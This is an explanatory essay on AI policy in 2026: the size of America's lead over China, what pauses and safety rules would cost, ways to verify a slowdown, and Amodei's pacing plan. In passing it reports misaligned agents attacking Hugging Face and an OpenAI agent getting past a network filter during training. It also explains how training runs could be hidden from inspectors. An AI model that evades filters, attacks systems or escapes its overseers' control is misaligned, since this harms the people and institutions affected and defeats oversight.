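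Interpretations of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, differed widely. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, the British and American testing institutes found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (UK AISI and CAISI, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind overall, and most likely six.

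In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). This is a gap in test scores, which cannot be compared directly with a gap in months. When most models score above 90 per cent on a test, even a large difference in ability can change the score by only a few points.

Most of these measurements put China between four and eight months behind, but they compare released models. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese laboratories release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason.

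It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British estimate that open models were six to ten months behind in cyber capabilities at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind more recently. But American companies now use AI to develop new AI, which could widen their lead. Mowshowitz thinks China is fewer months behind than before, but that "the months are denser now". If so, a lead of the same number of months could bring a greater military advantage without giving legislators any more time.

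### How much delay does a lead buy?

Suppose the leader slows down while its rival continues at the same speed. A seven-month lead lasts seven months if the leader stops completely, or fourteen if it continues at half speed. The leader can stop for only four months if it wants to be three months ahead when it resumes.

| Lead in months | Longest full stop | Longest period at half speed | Longest full stop that keeps a three-month lead |
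|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| 24 | 24 | 48 | 21 |

The rows for seven months or more apply to the United States only if all its leading companies slow down together. A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over the next company, which Amodei says is rarely more than a few months.

The table also assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on what American companies do. ChinaTalk disputes this, comparing China to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. Besides distilling American models, Chinese laboratories can adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work and buy the same training data more cheaply a few months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that ideas spread through gossip and job changes, and that a breakthrough shows other laboratories it can be done. If American companies slowed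 down, their rivals would have less to copy.

ChinaTalk's estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. America's top laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as China's, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation lets China cut this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

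Suppose, for illustration, that distillation always halves the lead American companies would otherwise have, so that a measured gap of 6.5 months reflects an underlying lead of 13. If the companies stopped for six months, the underlying lead would fall to 7 months and the measured gap to 3.5. Chinese laboratories would catch up only after a 13-month pause, about twice as long as the measured gap suggests. They might catch up sooner, because they would have more time to copy models that were no longer improving, but copying alone would not easily take them past the American companies.

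The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a partial slowdown would shorten the lead. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth about 3.25 months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, the lead without distillation would fall from 13 months to just under 10. ChinaTalk concludes that if the United States restricted computing power or automated AI research, it would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. That strengthens the case for regulating American companies even without an agreement with China.

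ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to wait longer before releasing new models. This would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese laboratories would also have to wait longer to copy them. But it would do little about misaligned AI inside the companies, which could keep building stronger models and using them internally. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was one used internally.

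Ending distillation would raise the lead to about 13 months on IFP's figures, just within Anthropic's range. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning also works poorly for programming, because a customer can still see the code the model writes and the actions it takes.

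Theft of the model itself would be worse. Whoever steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole system without needing to imitate it. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead, builds a system it considers dangerous and stops for nine months to make it safe. If someone steals the weights in the first month, the thief has the same dangerous system and may deploy it at once. The thief might have fewer chips to run it on, but the leader's pause would no longer prevent careless use of the system. A developer that plans to pause with a powerful model therefore needs very good security before it builds that model.

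### What would safety rules cost?

Most safety rules now under discussion would use far less of the lead than a pause would. Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten) that they would add only 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training a model. He is referring to laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

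Alexander bases his estimate of the cost of testing on METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar work on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million. If the next flagship model costs $25 billion or more to train, testing would add about 0.1 per cent to that cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the figure to about 1 per cent. He expects campaigners to ask next for outside audits and chips that reveal their location, which might add another 1 per cent.

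Alexander assumes that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If training cost 2 per cent more, the largest model the United States could train would be about 9.8 times as big as China's largest, instead of ten times. At one to two years for every tenfold advantage, the United States would lose between three and six days of its lead.

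Alexander accepts that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such burdens. Costs might then double, and by the same conversion the United States would lose about four to seven months, which could be its whole lead. But chip exports could matter even more. He cites IFP projections of the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add about 30 times as much as China, but large-scale legal chip sales to China could reduce this to 1.7 times. If these ratios applied to all their computing power, the difference between them would be worth 15 to 30 months.

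He has a good point against people who oppose testing laws because of China but want to sell China advanced chips. He also argues that safety rules could lengthen the American lead, since SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft.

However, his estimate covers only the cost of testing and reporting, and a law that made companies act on the results could cost much more. If a test showed that a model was dangerous and the law barred further training until the company fixed it, the delay could last months. The estimate therefore does not show that the kind of slowdown Amodei wants would use up little of the lead. Alexander would not claim that it does, since he notes that most people who want a pause want every country to join it.

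### Do leaders slow down?

In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition follows the logic of spending a lead, since a company that stops while level with its competitors may simply let them move ahead. But the leading companies are usually close together, so the condition may seldom be met, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant. The change also supports Anthropic's claim that close races discourage safety, because Anthropic weakened its own safety promise during one.

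Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, though neither had a large lead over the other. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

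Like the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, these pauses show that companies sometimes stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a leader would stop for long as a precaution, because they followed failures the companies already knew about. Two weeks is also about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That comes closer to deliberately spending a lead, but it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help greatly.

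A government might also never consider its lead large enough to spend. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that several people in Washington told her stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how large the lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone reasoning this way could say the same about a two-year lead.

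Qian thinks the obstacle to slowing down is anxiety more than a lack of progress. People who accept that American models are better still worry about China's other advantages, even those that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

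One remedy would be for the leader to announce in advance how large a lead it needs and how much it will slow down once it has that lead. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months comes with no such commitment. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a government or company wants a lead to be careful or only to win.

### Does building a lead provoke the race?

Efforts to gain a lead may make the rival try harder to catch up. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that chip controls give Beijing a reason to become independent of American technology. In an interview with the newsletter AI Proem, Paul Triolo argues that the controls have pushed China into a broad effort covering chips, memory, software and cloud computing. The controls could then leave the United States with less time for caution than it expected.

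Alexander discusses a version of this objection in which a large American lead moves making its own chips from roughly fifth to first among China's national priorities. He replies that Beijing would pursue independence anyway, because it has wanted this for decades and has often learned to make foreign technology for itself. Anthropic likewise notes that China's main programmes for the chip industry began years before the controls. Alexander adds that people who want to keep the American lead small to avoid frightening China cannot also oppose safety rules on the grounds that the rules might shrink that lead.

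The reply is convincing about chips, since China was plainly trying to make its own before the controls, but it is less convincing about AGI. China might begin a hurried programme to build AGI only when it saw that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. And if the United States says it wants a lead in order to set the rules for everyone else, China has little reason to believe that it will use the lead to slow down.

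How much the provocation matters depends on when transformative AI arrives. Alexander thinks China will need until about 2035 to compete seriously on computing power and will probably have the advantage after that. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, as Anthropic expects, any growth the controls spurred in China's chip industry would come too late to affect who leads. If it arrives in the late 2030s, the controls may have helped to create a stronger rival, and an American lead gained in the 2020s might be gone before anyone needed to use it.

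## Can rivals agree to slow down?

A lead lets one side be careful for a while, but for a slowdown to outlast that lead, the rivals have to slow down together. An agreement to do so needs four things. Both sides have to define the limit the same way. Each needs a way to check that the other keeps to it, which arms-control specialists call verification. A side that cheats has to lose more than it gains, and both sides have to benefit from the agreement as a whole.

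A limit on the speed of AI development is difficult to define because nobody can inspect "speed". Governments could instead cap the computation used to train a model, the number of chips a developer runs, or the share of research that AI does without people. Computation is the easiest of these to count, but a fixed cap becomes looser as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every year, in three years a developer under the cap could build a model that would take eight times the permitted computation today. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, renegotiating each time.

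The choice of limit also affects who gains. If the United States and China both halved their speed, America would keep its lead. If both accepted the same ceiling, China could keep advancing until it reached the ceiling too, and the lead would disappear. American officials would therefore probably prefer a limit on speed, and Chinese officials would probably prefer a common ceiling, even if both wanted to reduce the danger.

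Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma show how inspections and penalties work together. Joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4 and a joint race 2. Suppose a side that cheats gets 4 if nobody notices, and 2 if the other side finds out and starts racing as well. Cheating is then worthwhile on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 50 per cent. If sanctions reduced the value of a discovered breach to 1, a one-in-three chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating.

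Rivals also have to discover cheating early enough. Suppose both sides promise to go at half speed, but one secretly continues at full speed, gaining half a month of progress on the other every month. If the other side takes six months to find out, the cheat has gained three months. A victim that started seven months ahead would still be four months ahead, but one that started level would be three months behind. Close rivals therefore need faster and more reliable checks than distant ones. Because the United States currently leads, it can tolerate imperfect verification better than it could in a tied race.

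### Ways of checking compliance

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. A training run of 10²⁷ operations that takes 100 days needs about 290,000 chips if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieves in practice. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, these chips draw about 400 megawatts, as much as about 300,000 American homes. Today, satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and governments can compare the images with sales records because only a few companies make advanced chips.

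But it misses a good deal. A developer could spread the same run over ten sites of 29,000 chips each, which would look like ordinary commercial data centres, though the training would be slower and harder to organise. Smuggled chips do not appear in any honest sales record. A count of the chips in China would also miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued rules against such remote access on 16 November 2026. If the rules work, they will make Chinese computing power scarcer and easier to count, but they will also give China another reason to make its own chips, which outsiders find harder to trace.

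Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are being used for. An observer could once have distinguished training from ordinary use fairly well, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data. But in reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing answers for the developer to score, which from outside looks very much like answering customers. A developer could therefore claim that a data centre is serving the public while using it to improve a model.

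Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run, and an inspector would rerun randomly chosen segments to check whether each led from one snapshot to the next. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the segments, an inspector who checked 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. But the inspector would learn nothing about chips that the developer had left out of the log.

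A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further by putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to block forbidden uses.

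Location checks are close to practical use, but more ambitious designs need years of research. A government that owns a chip can take it apart in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that a secure processor would withstand a determined attack by a state. Millions of existing chips also lack these features, and China would have little reason to trust an American chip that reports on its user.

People inside a company can learn things that satellites and chips can't detect, such as why staff ignored an alarm or how much of the research AI now does. An inspector with access to the code, training records and employees can check compliance today if the company cooperates. The METR and Redwood investigators learned a lot about the attack on Hugging Face in six days at OpenAI, even though their agreement restricted what they could examine. An inspector would still miss a secret project at another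 site. Inspections between hostile states are even harder, because an inspector who understands a training run well enough to judge it may also learn how to copy it.

Governments can test models that companies release, as CAISI does with Chinese ones, but only after the models have been built, and they can't test models that companies keep for themselves. Spies and whistleblowers may expose a secret project, since a large one needs hundreds of engineers. But they are unreliable, and an employee in China who reports to a foreign government runs a much greater risk than one in California who talks to a journalist. A government may also be unable to publish what its spies have found without revealing who they are.

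Combining these methods would catch more breaches but would also raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system detects 90 per cent of breaches, gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the months without one, and breaches occur in 2 per cent of months. Only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be real. Governments that resumed racing after every alarm would usually be responding to a false one, so they need a procedure for asking questions and making further visits before anyone retaliates.

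The United States and China could probably verify compliance with a cap on very large training runs fairly well within a few years, and could start with the largest sites now. But they could hardly verify compliance with a limit on how much research AI does unless each let the other's inspectors into its laboratories.

### What a missile treaty can teach

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how much inspection two hostile governments can accept. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them. Each told the other how many missiles it had and where. Inspectors then checked the lists, watched the destruction and made further visits at short notice. The United States also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory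 at Votkinsk in Russia to check that the missiles leaving it were of a permitted type. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Inspection at the factory gate has a close equivalent in AI, where inspectors could watch the few plants that make advanced chips and track each chip to a registered data centre. The treaty also shows that inspectors do not need to see everything. At Votkinsk, they could measure and X-ray the missiles leaving the plant without learning how to build them.

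The comparison fails in other respects. Because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, a single one was proof of a breach. An agreement on AI would permit most uses of the chips it covered, so inspectors would need to know what each data centre was doing. Cutting up a missile eliminates it, but a developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few hard drives. Both governments could also give up these missiles because they had thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would have no substitute for it. And the missiles belonged to the two governments that signed, while private companies own most advanced AI and would lose money by complying.

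Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. Withdrawal was the only real penalty available, and it freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. American officials had also complained that China, which never signed, could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. An agreement between the United States and China on AI would face the same complaint about any third country that came close to the frontier.

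### Amodei's plan

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes a way to start before the hardest problems of verification are solved. He gives two reasons. The first is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones in that attack but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

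Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first called for one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This fits the point that safety research needs good models as well as time, but it leaves out the slow work that doesn't need good models. Governments could have spent the years since 2023 designing inspections, registering chips and getting to know their counterparts, all of which would now be useful.

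His plan has three steps, which need not follow one another strictly:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
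- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and according to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination among companies is legally harder, because competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law even if their motive is safety. This is presumably why Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination will require government support.

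The order is sensible, because evaluators inside the companies could supply the information that any later agreement would need. They would be less useful for an agreement with China. Beijing has no obvious reason to trust an American organisation's word that American companies have slowed down, and Washington would not trust a Chinese organisation's word about DeepSeek. Global coordination would need inspectors whom both sides accept, or methods that don't require trust in the inspector.

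Amodei also makes protecting the American position a condition. He says pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and in his November sequel he describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Not sacrificing any of the lead is hard before China joins, because a slowdown by American companies alone would use up part of it. Tighter export controls might make up for some of the loss.

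The chip controls also make an agreement harder to negotiate. Amodei would ask China to accept limits and inspections while the United States continued to deny it chips. China would still gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and from slower American progress, but it would give up its chance of catching up. The most obvious concession to offer in return is access to chips, which Amodei rules out. He may be right, since chips sold to China would be hard to take back if it broke the agreement. But this leaves little to bargain with, so he would have to rely largely on Beijing's own fear of losing control.

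### The November principles

In his second essay, Amodei proposes five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming complete, and it would pace progress at the frontier as a whole. Unlike the September plan, it would bind companies that had not volunteered. Anthropic has taken what he calls first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, and its embedded evaluators have started work.

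Risk assessments, tests and audits would mostly extend what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require. Speed limits would be a new kind of rule, meant to prevent AI from developing its own successors without effective human control. Legislators might cap the computing power that AI agents use for research, require people to approve each major change to a training run, or set a minimum time between generations of AI.

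Each of these speed limits has a gap. A cap on computing power does little if the agents find methods that need less of it. A rule requiring human approval could become a formality if a tired engineer is approving two hundred changes a day. A minimum interval is easy to check for released models but not for the versions a company uses internally, where recursive self-improvement would take place. Evaluators inside the company could partly close each gap, so the limits would depend heavily on those evaluators being competent and free to report what they see.

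Some protection would still depend on promises. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The promise may well be sincere, but outsiders cannot check what a company believes, and Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause when its competitors were close behind.

### Too much or too little?

President Trump objected to the plan at once. By mid-September, according to Axios, he had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that later that month, after meeting Xi in Washington, he said America would not be "putting on brakes". He estimated that America was at least a year ahead of China, perhaps a year and a half, and suggested that people wanted to stop American progress because of that lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen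 in November, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

There is a serious argument behind this. The leader has the most to lose from an agreement that fails, since it gives up progress at once and may discover too late that its rival did not. Trump's estimate of an 18-month lead weakens the argument, though most measurements put China only four to eight months behind. With an 18-month lead, the United States could go at half speed for a year while China did not slow down at all, and still be a year ahead. A president who believes in such a lead therefore has less reason to fear a modest slowdown, unless he wants to keep all of the lead for other purposes.

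His remarks are a stronger argument against inspections than against talks. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. That position would allow a telephone line to Beijing but not Chinese inspectors in San Francisco. Without some reciprocal access, the two governments could monitor each other only through satellites, sales records and spies. David Sacks has a different objection, that rules would protect the largest companies, which applies to American legislation whether or not China ever signs an agreement.

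Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants much more than Amodei does. She has called on Congress to rein in the frontier laboratories, urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's essay calls on researchers to leave the "default path", but the conclusion that development should stop was Ansari's.

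A pause would be easier to verify than pacing in one respect, because any large training run would be a breach and inspectors would not have to judge whether it was too fast. But they would still have to distinguish training from ordinary use, since companies would keep running their existing models. Banning superintelligence also requires defining it before anyone has built it. In practice, legislators would need to cap computation or capability some way below the dangerous level, and developers would dispute where that level was. A pause by American companies alone would use up their lead over China faster than pacing would, so Ansari's proposal depends even more than Amodei's on whether China joins.

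The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, argues in *the limits of a coalition of democracies* that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, a coalition of democracies is too narrow to govern them. It wants the UN General Assembly to start a process on verification before the next major leap in capability. Under its proposal, the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central part in setting testing standards, and a body with broad legitimacy would have authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

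Countries that will never build frontier AI would also suffer from a catastrophe, so they have a fair claim to be heard. They could also help trace chips that pass through their ports and data centres. But no UN body could restrict an American or Chinese system without the consent of that country's government, and bringing in more countries would probably take longer. If Amodei is right that the danger could grow sharply within a year, a wider process would come too late to be the first safeguard, though it might still lead to a more lasting one.

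### What had been agreed by December 2026

By December 2026 there were several statements and commitments about AI safety, but no enforceable agreement that required rivals to slow down.

| Step | Kind | Content | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Public appeal | Support for slower development | Nobody | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | One company's promise | Access for outsiders like that of an employee | The evaluators | Damage to its reputation |
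| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Promise by six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors | None in law |
| US–China AI Dialogue | Talks | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Nobody | None |
| US–China incident channel | Promise to communicate | Alerts about serious incidents | No method announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Spoken promise | People take part in major military decisions | No method announced | None announced |

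The letter, to which Amodei's September essay links, shows that the idea has support beyond one company. But anyone can sign an appeal and carry on as before. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI committed to more in the White House accord of 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police". Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and, according to NDTV Profit, called it "morally binding". The accord may improve safety, because an auditor who reports to a board can find problems that the company's managers missed or hid. But it does not limit how fast the companies go, and a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law.

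At their September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the two governments described the agreement in similar terms but left open what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. These details would matter if AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, because an American official would have to convince Beijing quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered the attack. The official might not know who was behind it in the first days, since OpenAI needed more than a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

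*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, raises the same concern about missing definitions. It says that further coordination is impossible unless both sides agree on what a major risk is and which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also calls for rules on which incidents each side must report through the channel, how soon and in what detail, with consequences for failing to report. A California state senator told the account that his state could begin building trust while the federal government moved slowly. California could share its experience with safety laws, but the US Constitution does not let a state make a treaty.

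On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described more modest aims. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), would go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such shared duties would be easier to agree on than a limit on the pace of development, because they would do little to weaken either side's competitive position. However, they would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model that carried out most of it.

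Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The following day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, in Czech).

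Joe Biden and Xi reached a similar understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations and is correspondingly vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. A commander might approve a whole campaign and leave each strike to a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can act faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The Trump-Xi understanding could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not slow the development of more capable AI.

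The talks have continued despite considerable friction. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing objected but did not cancel. This suggests that export controls and dialogue can coexist, at least while the talks require little of either side. Kyle Chan, now a Brookings fellow, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

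The next round was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It is unclear whether it took place as planned or what it produced. The agenda that Bessent had outlined included no limit on development, so even a successful meeting would probably have brought only better communication and some shared testing methods. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round, which gives the dialogue senior backing, but officials prepared the second within the two countries' trade talks, which exposes it to trade disputes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry was already threatening countermeasures against the new chip rules. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff truce still unsettled.

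## Which actions help under both frames?

Someone who can't decide between caution and competition can still look for actions that help either way. In *Call to Vigilance*, a 2021 essay published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains that he ended his series of essays without the usual call to action because it is often unclear which actions help and which do harm. But he names four things that seem to him clearly worth doing: technical research on alignment, research on the open strategic questions, making governments and societies "nicer", and increasing the number of people who take the stakes seriously.

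### Testing Karnofsky's list

Alignment research appeals to both sides, but it can also make AI more useful. That attracts customers and investment, which leaves less time to prepare for transformative AI. Karnofsky's first example of alignment research is training AI systems on human feedback, which later helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted to use. The investment that followed sped up the whole field.

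Whether such research helps on balance depends on which stage of development it shortens. In the earlier illustration, researchers made 1 unit of safety progress a month with today's models and 8 with models as good as human researchers. Suppose a new technique is worth 5 units but shortens development by two months. The net effect is a gain of 3 units if those months come from the present stage, but a loss of 11 if they come from the later one. Methods for detecting misalignment are a safer choice than methods for making AI more helpful, because customers will pay less for them, which makes them less likely to speed up development.

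The main doubt about strategic research is whether anyone will act on it. *The current bottleneck is political will* points out that the United States still doesn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap precaution that specialists have long recommended. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He thinks that roughly 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably remove most of the problem of misaligned AI, but the number he expects companies to adopt has fallen sharply. If he is right, persuading companies to adopt these measures matters more than finding new ones. Some research still has to come before the political will, because a government that suddenly wants an agreement can't use inspection equipment that nobody has designed.

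Better government at home helps no matter who wins the international competition, because it makes a victory by one's own side less dangerous. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests laws that would subject autonomous weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures, bar police from using fully autonomous weapons, and give anyone facing legal action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. But such reforms take years, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

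Karnofsky's fourth action is the riskiest. He wants more people, especially in AI companies and governments, who expect AI to change the world quickly, take misalignment seriously and want the best outcome for everyone. But someone who adopts only the first of these views may try to win the race, as Karnofsky has warned. Talented employees also help a company move faster.

### Eight actions compared

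| Action | If caution matters most | If competition matters most | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | Helps, by keeping dangerous models from careless people | Helps, by preserving the lead | Whether the owner is more careful than the thief |
| Alignment research | Usually helps | Helps, because the winner needs AI it can control | Whether it adds more safety than speed |
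| Research on verification | Helps, by making agreements possible | Helps a little, by exposing a rival's cheating | Whether inspectors can check models without learning to copy them |
| Independent evaluation | Helps | Makes little difference | Whether anyone can stop a project that fails |
| Export controls | Unclear | Helps | Whether they slow the rival more than they provoke it |
| Faster data-centre building | Usually harms | Helps | Whether the chips train stronger models or serve customers |
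| Publishing research openly | Unclear | Harms | Whether rivals accept the same limits |
| A unilateral pause | Helps if it is short | Usually harms | Whether the rival's progress depends on the leader's |

Research on verification is cheap for what it offers. According to Kokotajlo, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. By contrast, Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let people stop worrying about alignment. Someone who puts competition first can support verification research without supporting a treaty, because building the equipment doesn't oblige anyone to sign. Inspections are harder to accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, concedes that verification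 could leak sensitive information and that the halt would give up the American lead.

Building data centres while an agreement holds can do harm if the agreement later collapses. Kokotajlo thinks two governments that agreed to slow down but kept adding chips might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, so the new race would be much faster than the one they had stopped. He therefore wants any data centres built after a deal to be destroyed if the deal fails, a condition few investors would welcome.

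A company could also pause and let its competitors overtake it. Greenblatt and his co-author Thomas Larsen consider this in a rough draft that *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. The company would put all its resources into safety and offer the results to whoever took the lead. It would also pass Karnofsky's test of sincerity, since it would be giving up its own chance of winning. But the new leader might not use the results, and Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives would strongly resist the idea. (Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.)

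### Protecting model weights

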